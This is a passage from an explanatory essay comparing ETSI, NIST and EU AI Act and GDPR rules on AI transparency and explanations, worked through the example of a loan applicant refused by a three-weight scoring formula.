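The statement of purpose has to be unambiguous, precise and well structured, and readers should not need other documents to understand it. ETSI recommends that designers record how they looked for bias in the data and how they compensated for it. They may also need to show why they chose one data source over similar ones, even if the reason was cost. ETSI points out that model cards already provide much of this documentation and that datasheets serve the same aims.

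Data quality is the only element that is not mandatory, although it may be the most likely to expose a problem with the loan formula. The lender could provide every mandatory element without mentioning that it has no repayment data on refused applicants.

The mandatory elements also fall short of the stated purpose. A layperson is supposed to understand the main processing steps, but no element requires a description of them beyond the role of the AI. Elsewhere ETSI recommends, but does not require, making clear where a system's reasoning takes place and which data and algorithm it relies on. The lender would not have to disclose that its formula is a weighted sum of three features.

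ETSI expects documentation to help reveal bias. In its example, a recruitment system is designed to filter candidates by a personal characteristic instead of by merit, and the explicability and transparency requirements reveal this purpose. That could work when designers chose the bias and described it honestly. It is less likely to work if a neural network has learned by itself to mark down certain postcodes, because nobody would have written this into the statement of purpose.

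The garden camera is also unusually easy for a layperson to check, since she already knows what a dog looks like. The loan applicant has no comparable knowledge for checking the lender's output. Even if the lender let her submit trial applications, she would see its decisions but couldn't tell whether they were right.

### Run-time explicability

Run-time explicability is a service that operates while the system is running. It collects, maintains, validates and makes available evidence about the purpose of an action and the data that contributed to it, so that people can judge whether the action was valid when the system took it. ETSI intends the service for the developer and other stakeholders in the supply chain, and does not mention people affected by a decision.

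Static explicability is a prerequisite, so a lender cannot replace the documents with logs. The service adds questions about what happens to data between collection and preparation for use, and about how the system reweights data as it learns. If the lender's software refitted the formula every month, the lender would have to describe what drives the changes.

| Logging provision | Status |
|---|---|
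| The documentation identifies which events the system logs | Required |
| Each record contains enough to identify what triggered the event | Required |
| The time of the event, and the clock or reference point behind it | Recommended |
| The versions of the software involved | Recommended |
| The hardware involved | Recommended |
| The data involved and its supply chain | Recommended |
| The party liable for resolving the effects of the event is clear | Recommended |

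ETSI's goal is that "the rationale for a decision is clear". It does not ask for a detailed record of every decision, because an AI system may make decisions so quickly that creating and securely storing the records could overload it. Overload is a reasonable concern for a telecommunications network that makes thousands of decisions a second, but a lender can easily store a few figures for each application.

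ETSI does not explain how the rationale for a decision can be clear if nobody recorded the decision in detail. For a neural network, a record might list the trigger as "score below the threshold" without giving the reason the score was low.

The designer must also define and publish the system's expected accuracy, preferably as precision and recall. Precision is the share of the system's positive decisions that are correct, and recall is the share of the cases deserving a positive decision that receive one:

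precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

In one of ETSI's examples, a face-recognition system recognises 150 people and admits 100 of them to a secure building. Of those 100, 98 are entitled to enter, so precision is 98%. But 120 people are entitled to enter, so the system wrongly keeps out 22 of them, and recall is 98/120, or about 82%.

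A lender with the same figures would have refused 22 people who would have repaid. Recall therefore matters more to applicants, but it is also harder to obtain because data on refused applicants is missing. ETSI acknowledges that both measures are reliable only when the correct answers are known. It recommends both but does not require them, so a lender could publish only its precision.

ETSI TS 104 224 discusses methods for explaining single outputs in a short clause on explainable AI research, which ETSI describes as "complementing" its own approaches. ETSI notes that such methods have exposed misleading patterns that models learned from their training data, but the clause does not require or recommend using any of them. Most of ISO/IEC TS 6254, by contrast, is devoted to classifying such methods.

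### Is explicability part of transparency?

ETSI says its problem statement identified explicability as "one element of achieving transparency". In the clause on run-time evidence, ETSI calls transparency a prerequisite of explicability. Taken literally, the two statements are circular, because a lender, for example, would need each property before it could have the other.

One way to reconcile them is to treat transparency as happening in stages. The lender opens its system to inspection, which lets it show how it reached a decision, and this makes the decision more transparent. But "transparency" would then mean both the initial access and the complete openness at the end, and ETSI's definition covers only the latter. The problem statement does not settle the matter, because in its clause on explainability ETSI writes that decision-making should be "transparent, understandable and explainable",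 without making any of these a part of another.

The templates at the end of the specification are more consistent. The run-time statement begins with the static statement, and the transparency statement begins with both. The transparency statement then adds, for each data source, verified identification of the source, proof of who is liable for it and proof of consent to use the data. A lender using the templates would have to finish its explicability statements before its transparency statement. The templates are not binding, but they are the best evidence that ETSI treats explicability as part of transparency, as the EU expert group does. The bracketed remark about a prerequisite may be a slip.

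On this reading, the rest of transparency is mostly about where data came from and whether anyone has tampered with it. ETSI mentions cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file that change if someone alters the file. If the lender got its late-payment records from a credit bureau, a hash could show that nobody had changed them on the way, but not that the bureau had recorded the payments correctly.

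### The risk of model extraction

Openness can make a system easier to attack. The threat ETSI names is model extraction, in which someone copies or steals the model. The applicant who worked out the loan formula from three counterfactuals carried out a small extraction. The documents required for static explicability would have helped her much less, since they need not include weights or explain individual scores.

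ETSI responds with Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle for cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The principle only partly applies to a lender's scoring model. A bank can publish its encryption method because it can keep the key secret and replace it if someone steals it, but a scoring model has no separate key. The weights that the lender wants to protect are also what would best explain the model's decisions. ETSI accepts that methods for making a model open while protecting it from theft are still under development.

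How open a system should be depends on the context. In ETSI's example, a company can reasonably be expected to fully open a system that is high-risk under the AI Act, "at least to the assessors". A lender could do this without opening the system to loan applicants.

### What the refused applicant would receive

ETSI wants laypeople to be able to understand the static documents, so the applicant should be able to follow them if she sees them. But the designer has to publish only the expected accuracy. The other mandatory elements must be in the system's documentation, which ETSI does not require the lender to show applicants.

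With access, she would learn what the formula is for, where the past loans came from and who is liable for correcting errors. The last could help her most. If both late payments belonged to someone else with the same name, she would know whom to ask for a correction. Without those late payments, her score would be 2.4 and she would get the loan.

However, she might not learn that the late payments had counted against her. The log might contain the figures and the software version, but ETSI designed the run-time service for developers and their supply chain. If the lender took "show your working" literally, it would send her the sum 2.0 + 0.4 − 1.6 = 0.8 and explain what each number stood for, but no mandatory provision requires this.

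## NIST: transparency and explainability as separate characteristics

ETSI's templates make explicability part of transparency. NIST, the US measurement institute, separates transparency from explainability in its *AI Risk Management Framework*, released on 26 January 2023, and distinguishes both from interpretability. According to the framework, its use is voluntary, so a lender doesn't have to follow it.

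### Two of seven characteristics

NIST's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems, two of which are "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable". The other five concern validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, privacy, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST pairs transparency with accountability because accountability depends on transparency. In the chapter's diagram, "accountable and transparent" is a vertical box alongside the other characteristics because it relates to all of them. For example, an outsider who knows nothing about a lender's system can hardly judge whether it is accurate, secure or fair.

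NIST defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system "and its outputs" is available to the people interacting with it, whether or not they know they are doing so. ISO/IEC 22989 mentions only information about the system. NIST's wording is better for the applicant because it would include a record of her score. She is probably covered even if she filled in a paper form and never learned that software had scored it, although one could dispute whether she was "interacting" with the system. The information ranges from design decisions and training data to who decided to deploy the system. NIST also wants organisations to consider the resources needed to provide it and the need to protect trade secrets.

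Explainability is "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation". Interpretability concerns what an output means, given what the system was designed to do.

NIST accepts that an organisation may have to choose between accurate predictions and interpretability, or between interpretability and privacy. It does not say which should take priority, but it wants the organisation to make the choice openly and be able to justify it. On this view, a lender that replaced its three-weight formula with a neural network to reduce its losses should be open about that choice.

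### The version in force

NIST is revising the framework, but the 2023 text is still current. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), one reason for the revision is that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's definitions of transparency, explainability and interpretability mention none of these, so the instruction alone is no reason to change them. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and released a concept note for another on critical infrastructure in April 2026.

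The framework's name may change too. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* describes an executive order of 29 September 2026 that directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" but leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. NIST modified its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) the day after the order. The page has the new title but still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework".

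### What, how and why after a refusal

According to NIST, transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability "why" it made that decision and what the decision means to the user. The table applies these questions to the refused loan.

| Question | Three-weight formula | Large neural network |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? (transparency) | The formula scored an income of 50, savings of 4 and two late payments at 0.8, and the lender refused the loan | The network scored the same figures below its threshold, and the lender refused the loan |
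| How? (explainability) | It multiplied each figure by its weight and added the results: 2.0 + 0.4 − 1.6 | It carried out millions of multiplications, with non-linear steps between them |
| Why, and what does it mean? (interpretability) | Her late payments did most to lower her score, and the lender considers her too unlikely to repay | The lender considers her too unlikely to repay, but someone has to apply a post-hoc method to find out why |

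For the network, each question needs a separate answer. The lender's log records what happened. An engineer with the weights could show how the network made the decision by listing every step of the calculation, and still not know which of the applicant's circumstances mattered. A counterfactual search could partly explain why the network made that decision.

One line of arithmetic, 2.0 + 0.4 − 1.6 = 0.8, answers nearly every question about the formula's score. It could come straight from a log, and it shows how the formula works and that late payments took 1.6 off the score. This is only a weak objection to NIST's division, because different questions can have the same answer.

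A bigger difficulty is that NIST places some information under more than one heading. It treats a model's structure as part of transparency, but it also recommends addressing a lack of explainability by describing how the system functions, in terms suited to the listener. The lender's statement that it uses a weighted sum of three features would fit under both headings.

NIST also suggests tracing a system's decisions back to parts of its training data to aid transparency and accountability. If this showed that the network refused the applicant largely because of a batch of loans from a recession year, it would help explain why the network refused her. Yet NIST puts this tracing under transparency, which is supposed to cover what happened.

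The word "how" causes a similar problem when people are involved. If a loan officer overruled the formula, an account of how he reached his decision would belong to transparency, which includes how end users make decisions and who those users are. An account of how the formula reached its score would belong to explainability. The difference doesn't matter to an applicant who wants to know how the bank decided.

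The three questions are more useful for checking a lender's reply than for sorting the lender's files. An applicant could check whether her letter explained what the system did, how it works and why it refused her. A letter that listed her figures and described the network's layers would cover what the system did and how it works, but not why it refused her, which is what she asked.

She would need to be careful with the vocabulary, though. In ISO/IEC 22989, an explanation is supposed to answer "Why?", and in ISO/IEC TS 6254 explainability concerns the reasons for a system's behaviour. NIST, however, treats "why" as a matter of interpretability. The letter about layers could therefore count towards explainability in NIST's sense but meet neither ISO/IEC definition.

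### Four principles for an explanation

NIST's 2021 report on explainable AI also lists transparency as a separate characteristic, but its definition of an explanation covers much of it. Phillips and colleagues define an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or its process, and "process" includes documentation about the system and information on its data. A note on where the lender's past loans came from could therefore be part of an explanation in the 2021 report, whereas the 2023 framework puts training data under transparency.

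They accept that some AI systems may not need explanations. For those that do, they propose four principles:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended recipients can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how its process works.
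- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The first principle sets no quality standard for explanations, so a lender could satisfy it with a reason that nobody could follow or that was false. The second and third principles address these faults separately because an explanation can have one without the other.

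Suppose the lender writes, "With an income of 60,000 you would have got the loan." This explanation is meaningful, because any applicant can understand it, but it is inaccurate. An income of 60 would have given her 2.4 + 0.4 − 1.6 = 1.2, still well below 2.0. She might take a second job, apply again and get another refusal.

Now suppose the lender writes that **w** · **x** = 0.8 < 2.0, where **w** = (0.04, 0.10, −0.8) and **x** = (50, 4, 2). This explanation is accurate and complete. One of the lender's engineers could read it at a glance, but most applicants would learn nothing from it. Whether an explanation is meaningful depends on who receives it and what they want it for. Phillips and colleagues add that what a person finds meaningful can change as they gain experience with a system.

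They also cite research suggesting that people may find it easier to understand why a system did something than why it did not do something else. Both kinds of explanation can apply to the same refusal. A refused applicant may find "your late payments lowered your score" easier to understand than "your savings were too low for approval", but the second is more useful if she plans to reapply.

An explanation can be simple and still accurate. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a professor who explains the technical details of a finding to a colleague but gives friends a much simpler account. "Your late payments did most to lower your score" leaves out the arithmetic, but it is true. The sentence about an income of 60,000 is just as simple but false. Under ISO/IEC TS 6254, a justification can count as an explanation even if it does not identify what caused the decision. A justification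 that cited the wrong cause would fail NIST's third principle.

The principle is easy to apply to the lender's letter, which anyone with the formula can check in a minute. For more complicated systems, researchers in 2021 were still developing ways to measure the accuracy of explanations. They already had standard measures for the accuracy of decisions, but a wrong decision can have an accurate explanation. If the two late payments belonged to someone else, the refusal would be a mistake, but a letter citing them would still describe the formula's calculation correctly and would be the applicant's best chance of discovering the mistake.

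The fourth principle covers when a system should withhold an answer. In Phillips and colleagues' example, someone gives a picture of an apple to a bird-classification system, which could reply that it found no bird. The loan system should likewise decline to score a mortgage application, and perhaps one from a self-employed person with an irregular income. A model card can include a warning about such people, but under this principle the system itself would have to detect when the warning applied, which would help applicants who had never seen the card.

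### A draft standard for documenting models and datasets

NIST is working on documentation standards separately, through a project it announced in March 2025. The project produces "zero drafts", full proposals that NIST writes with public input and then hands to a standards body. NIST hopes this will speed up the usual standards process. One of the first two drafts is about documentation and the other is about testing.

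The original topic could have included whole AI systems. NIST's *Extended Outline* (September 2025) proposed narrowing it to datasets and models. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, responded by asking for clearer guidance on documenting systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The first full draft, from July 2026, still leaves systems out. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) attributes this to documentation practices being less mature for whole systems.

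NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 and described the next revision as "possibly final". It plans to then submit the text to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42, ISO/IEC's subcommittee on AI. If both committees take it up, the text could become an international standard, but they may change it first.

The draft covers documents that anyone can read, even when the model is secret. Amironesei and Dunietz advise organisations to make these documents correct, easy to understand, up to date and easy to find, and to leave out private or proprietary information. They treat transparency as an intermediate effect of documentation, and one that an organisation can adjust to suit its objectives. A lender might therefore describe its formula but withhold the weights.

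Most of the detail is in two templates, one with seven main fields for datasets and one with eight for models. A "profile" can add to a template for a particular use, and the draft includes a default profile for each template. The table shows the model fields, with entries the lender might write.

| Field | Basic template | Default profile | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required | Personal loan formula, version 3 |
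| Intended use | Optional | Recommended | Personal loans, not mortgages |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Required if outsiders can access the model under specific terms; otherwise recommended | For the lender's own use |
| Design | Optional | Recommended | A weighted sum of three features |
| Training | Optional | Recommended | The lender's past loans |
| Evaluation | Optional | Recommended | Share of approved borrowers who failed to repay |
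| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Recommended | A yearly refit |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended | The lender's policy for approving changes |

A document that only identifies the model could conform to the basic template. The default profile for models adds a short description and some conditional requirements, but only recommends publishing test results. The profile for datasets is stricter. It requires information on what a dataset contains, how its creators built it and, if it has a defined use, how they checked that it was suitable. An organisation that claims conformity must state whether it means the basic template or a particular profile, so a careful reader can find out how little documentation the claim might require.

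The default model profile has an optional entry for explainability under "Design". It covers any efforts to ensure that people can understand and interpret how the model produces its outputs, and can reason about what would have changed them. The lender could write that it chose a formula with three inputs so that its staff can recalculate any score. The applicant would learn from this that the lender can explain her refusal, and she could ask it to. The entry combines explainability and interpretability, without the framework's distinction between "how" and "why".

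Leaving out systems could matter even for a formula this small. The draft defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, excluding any later processing of its output. The three weights are clearly parameters, but the threshold of 2.0 arguably belongs to the surrounding system, as does any rule about when a loan officer may overrule the score. A lender could document its model in full, including the weights, and the applicant could calculate her score of 0.8 without learning that she needed 2.0. Software that searches for counterfactuals would probably fall outside the model too.

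Anyone may write a further profile, which can make optional fields compulsory and add new ones. A consumer group could write a lending profile that requires the threshold, error rates for self-employed applicants and an address for disputing a decision. Lenders could still conform to the basic template instead.

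## EU law: documents for deployers, explanations for affected people

NIST's framework and templates are voluntary, but a lender in the EU must obey two laws that bear on a refused applicant's request for reasons. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems much as older EU laws regulate products, and most of its duties apply to companies that build or use "high-risk" systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people rights over how organisations use their personal data.

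Recital 27 of the AI Act explains transparency, drawing on the expert group's 2019 guidelines. In the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, transparency requires companies to develop and use AI systems "in a way that allows appropriate traceability and explainability". It also means telling people when they are interacting with AI, informing deployers of a system's capabilities and limitations, and informing affected people of their rights.

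The recital therefore includes explanation in transparency. But a recital only helps people interpret a law, and this one describes the group's principles as non-binding. The binding articles deal with documents and explanations separately. Article 13, which has "transparency" in its title, covers what a provider tells a deployer. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, under "Remedies", and that article does not use the word "transparency".

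### Who owes what to whom

Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, reminds its members that AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk. This use appears in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. If a lender buys its scoring software, the seller is the provider and the lender is the deployer. A lender that builds its own scoring formula is both provider and deployer.

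It is debatable whether a three-weight formula is an AI system under the Act, whose definition requires a system to infer from its input how to generate outputs. The lender's software calculated the weights from past loans, which favours counting the formula as AI. A scoring sheet that a manager wrote by hand would probably fall outside the definition.

| Provision | Duty | Who owes it | To whom | Application date for a loan system |
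|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Technical documentation | Provider | Authorities and official assessors | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 12 | A system that can keep logs | Provider | Nobody directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13 | Output that the deployer can interpret, and instructions for use | Provider | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(11) | Notice that a high-risk system helps to decide | Deployer | The person the decision concerns | 2 December 2027 |
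| Article 50 | Notice of contact with AI, and labels on some AI content | Provider or deployer | People who meet the system or its content | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | Explanation of a decision | Deployer | The person affected | 2 August 2026, though a lender could dispute this |

### Files for the authorities

Article 11 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires technical documentation to demonstrate that a system complies with the Act and to give authorities and notified bodies (independent organisations that assess products) the information they need to check this. Under Annex IV, the documentation must describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the training data, and the testing. It must also assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret the outputs.

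For the loan system, a thorough file would contain the three weights and the threshold. An official could use it to work out why the formula refused any applicant, but the applicant has no right to see the file. Söderlund calls this kind of disclosure "qualified transparency" in *High-risk AI transparency?* (2025) and says the Act requires companies to give it to oversight bodies.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, lets small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, provide the Annex IV information in a simplified way. If they do, they must use a form that the Commission will design. The regulation also clarifies how bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can get documentation. They ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer where necessary. An applicant who suspected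 that the formula discriminated against her could complain to an equality body, which could then read the file on her behalf.

Authorities can sometimes demand explanations as well as documents. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises certain systems built on general-purpose models, can now order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". A national authority would instead supervise an ordinary lender that uses its own formula.

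Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must make the system traceable to a degree appropriate to its purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The Act prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It does not require a loan system to log the reason for each score. Deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months, while banks keep them with the records financial law already requires.

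### Instructions for the deployer

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply instructions for use that deployers can understand. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists the contents of these instructions, and the table shows some of them, with entries that a seller of the loan software might write.

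| Item in the instructions | Qualification | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | None | Personal loans |
| Expected accuracy and what may affect it | None | The share of approved borrowers who fail to repay; less accurate for irregular incomes |
| Technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining the output | "Where applicable" | The software lists how much each input contributed to a score |
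| Performance for specific people or groups | "When appropriate" | Separate error rates for self-employed applicants |
| Input specifications, or information about the training and test data | "When appropriate" | Past loans from three regions |
| Information that helps the deployer interpret the output | "Where applicable" | A score of 2.0 or more means approval |
| Human oversight measures, including those that help the deployer interpret outputs | None | A loan officer sees the contributions before confirming a refusal |
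| How to collect, store and interpret the logs | "Where relevant" | How to retrieve an old score |

The two entries closest to an explanation are both required only "where applicable". The most natural reading of the first is that a provider must describe any explanation features its system has. A deployer could argue that the entry applies whenever an output needs explaining, but it concerns the system's "technical capabilities and characteristics", which do not include features the system lacks.

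The opening requirement has no such qualification, so a provider cannot sell an uninterpretable system and leave both entries blank. How much this helps depends on what it means to "interpret" an output. A loan officer who knows that 0.8 is well below the threshold, and that few people with such scores repay, can interpret the score in one sense, which is close to NIST's use of "interpretability" for what an output means. Knowing this does not tell him which of the applicant's circumstances lowered the score. On the more demanding reading, he would need that information to use the score appropriately, for instance to notice that it depended on someone else's late payments. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, treats the Act's requirements on transparency and on interpretable outputs in separate sections.

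The lender owes the applicant an explanation under Article 86 but depends on the software's provider for the means to give one. Article 13 requires enough transparency to help providers and deployers meet their duties in Section 3 of the same chapter, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. A provider could therefore argue that it never had to design its network with the applicant's explanation in mind. A lender would be wise to require explanation features in its contract with the provider.

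The applicant might still be able to read the instructions for use, although providers write them for deployers. Providers of most Annex III systems must register each system in a public EU database, and the entry includes the instructions and a short description of the system's inputs and operating logic. She could learn there that the formula is less accurate for people with irregular incomes, even if the lender never told her.

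### Notice that AI is involved

Article 50 requires providers and deployers to tell people about AI in particular situations. According to the European Commission's summary, providers must design systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with AI, and must add machine-readable marks to generated content. Deployers must tell people about emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deepfakes, and some published texts on matters of public interest.

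If the lender's website has a chatbot, the applicant should learn that it is a machine. Software that scores her form in a back office does not interact with her directly, so Article 50 probably does not cover it. The expert group's 2019 right to know had the same gap.

Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires a deployer that uses an Annex III system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, to tell those people that it does so. This would cover applications made on a paper form. The notice need not give a reason for the decision, but applicants who receive it will know that there is a system to ask about.

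### The explanation in Article 86

The text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page gives an affected person the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. The explanations must cover what part the system played in reaching the decision, as well as "the main elements of the decision taken". The right has several conditions:

- The deployer based its decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one used in critical infrastructure.
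- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- EU law does not already give them the same right elsewhere, and no exception in EU or national law applies.

The third condition is easier to meet because it depends on the applicant's own view. She would not have to prove discrimination before asking for an explanation that might reveal it.

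The first is less clear. The article covers decisions taken "on the basis of" an output, but the recital explaining it, reproduced in Springlex (2024), refers to decisions based "mainly" on one. Suppose a loan officer refuses a loan after considering the score, a letter from the applicant's employer and his own meeting notes. The score was part of the basis for his decision but perhaps not the main part. The article's wording should prevail because recitals cannot narrow a binding provision, but the lender could cite the recital in a dispute.

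It is also unclear how much the lender has to explain. "Our software scored your application at 0.8, and we refuse applications below 2.0" describes the system's role. It arguably also covers the main elements of the decision, if those are the score and the threshold. But it doesn't tell the applicant what lowered her score. According to the recital, an explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and she could hardly contest the score without that information. This supports reading "the main elements" to include her late payments and savings.

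BEUC, a federation of consumer organisations that campaigned for the right, argues for this broader reading in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It says the explanation must enable consumers to challenge a decision effectively, and it names credit decisions among those concerned.

### What the 2026 amendment postponed

The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the legislators postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Union said the reasons were delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities.

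The postponement covers technical documentation, logs, instructions for use and the notice in Article 26(11), but not Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose generative systems were already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

Article 86 is also outside the postponed sections, so on a simple reading, a refused applicant has been able to request an explanation under it since August 2026. But the right concerns decisions based on a "high-risk AI system", and Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is in a postponed section. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so the right cannot apply before then. The applicant could reply that the legislators postponed three sections by name and left Article 86 alone. Her reply has some merit, but the lender's argument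 fits the structure of the Act better.

A second obstacle, which could last longer, is the amended Article 111(2). It applies the Act to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that were in use before the new date only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. On a literal reading, a lender that kept its old formula would be exempt from Article 86 as well as from the product rules, possibly permanently. The accompanying recital suggests a narrower purpose, because it describes the exemption mainly as permission to keep supplying an existing type of system without new requirements or certification. For systems that public authorities use, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

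Much would depend on what counts as a significant change. Replacing the formula with a neural network surely would count. Refitting the three weights every year to newer loans might not, although doing so could change who gets a loan.

### The older right in the GDPR

The applicant has a firmer claim under data protection law. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to the personal data that an organisation holds on them. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can also ask whether it makes automated decisions about them and, if so, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and learn the significance and expected consequences of the processing. This covers the decisions that Article 22 regulates, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

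Lawyers disagreed for years about whether "the logic involved" meant a general description of the system or the reasons for one person's result. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her not creditworthy enough, using an automated assessment. She asked the agency for information about the logic behind the assessment, and the data protection authority ordered it to answer. The agency resisted, citing trade secrets, and a federal court found that it had breached Article 15(1)(h). The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, refused because it thought the agency had already told her enough. She appealed, and the Vienna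 administrative court asked the Court of Justice what information the agency had to give her.

The Court held that she could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her personal data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access, and it must let her understand which of her data the agency used.

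Sending someone the algorithm is therefore not enough. A complex formula, or a detailed account of every step in the calculation, would not be concise and intelligible to them. The Court linked the explanation to other GDPR rights, to give one's views on an automated decision and to contest it. People cannot exercise these rights with information they don't understand. An applicant who received only the lender's vector equation, **w** · **x** = 0.8 < 2.0, would have a strong complaint even though the equation is correct.

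More usefully, the Court suggested that in a case of profiling, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Wachter and colleagues had proposed this form, called a counterfactual explanation, eight years earlier. The lender could write that savings of 16,000, with the same income and late payments, would have changed the result. The Court left the national court to decide whether such a statement was enough in the case before it.

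The word "actually" rules out some explanations that other documents would allow. Under ISO/IEC TS 6254, a lender could give a justification that had no effect on the system's decision, but the Court's ruling would require it to explain what the system did with her data. The complexity of the processing doesn't excuse the lender, and the Court provided no fallback like the one in the 2019 guidelines.

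### Trade secrets

A company may still object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data. The Court ruled that the company must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant can see.

The authority has to do this case by case. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would endanger a business or trade secret, and the Court held that a member state cannot decide the outcome in advance. For the loan formula, an authority might let the lender withhold the exact weights but require it to disclose that late payments lowered her score the most. Three exact counterfactuals would be a harder case, because an applicant could use them to work out the relative weights.

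### How the two rights differ

The GDPR right can cover decisions in which a person has the final say, although it appears to exclude them. In December 2023, the Court had already held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21) that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender or other third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. A case therefore stays within Article 22 even if a bank employee signs the decision but simply follows the score.

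| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for the automated decision, which may be a credit agency | The deployer that took the decision |
| Systems covered | Any automated processing of personal data, AI or not | High-risk AI in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| Human involvement | The decision, or a score that largely determines it, must be automated | A person may decide, with the output as a basis |
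| Subject of the explanation | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Disputes over trade secrets | An authority or court weighs the interests | No specific procedure in the article |

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already give the same right, so the GDPR takes precedence. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, concludes that the Article 86 right "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right and may have limited practical effect.

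That seems right for automatic refusals, but Article 86 adds something when a person weighs the score along with other evidence. If a loan officer considered both the score and an employer's letter before refusing a loan, the GDPR right might not apply. The applicant would want to know how much the score influenced the officer, and Article 86's phrase "the role of the AI system" covers this. She could then decide whether to dispute the score or the officer's judgement of the letter.

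Enforcement also differs. A company that denies someone access under the GDPR risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the AI Act, breaches of certain listed provisions, including Articles 26 and 50, can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Article 86 is not listed, and member states have to set their own penalties for breaches of it. The 2026 amendment extended the €15 million or 3% maximum to breaches of any applicable provision for systems that the AI Office supervises, but these would not normally include a lender's own formula.

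### The European standards

CEN and CENELEC develop standards for the AI Act through a joint committee, JTC 21. Its work on transparency includes a taxonomy and draft requirements.

CEN approved the taxonomy, ISO/IEC 12792, on 29 August 2025, and national standards bodies had until May 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards, according to ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025). It is now a European standard, but that does not make it a harmonised one. Its contents list has no annex linking its clauses to the AI Act, as a harmonised standard would normally have. Completing every entry would not give a lender a presumption of compliance with Article 13.

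The draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, the subjects of Articles 12, 13 and 14 of the AI Act. Because it is still a draft, a lender that follows it gains no presumption of conformity yet. When legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems in July 2026, they still referred to the "delayed availability of standards".

A standard of this kind could specify what a provider must tell deployers about its system's explanation features, and how a system should help them interpret its outputs. It could not determine what the applicant should receive under Article 86. Under Article 40 of the Act, following harmonised standards for high-risk systems gives a presumption of conformity with the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on those systems, including those in Article 13. Article 86 is outside that chapter, so following a harmonised standard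 does not give a lender a presumption that its explanations comply.

ISO/IEC TS 6254 covers explanation in much more detail, but it is a technical specification, and only a European standard can become a harmonised one. The lender could use it to choose an explanation method, but would have to check the wording of the two rights and the Court's judgments to see whether the result satisfied the law. The list of guidelines that the Commission must issue under the AI Act does not include any on Article 86 either.

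### What the lender owes the refused applicant

The applicant's claim depends on how the lender reached its decision.

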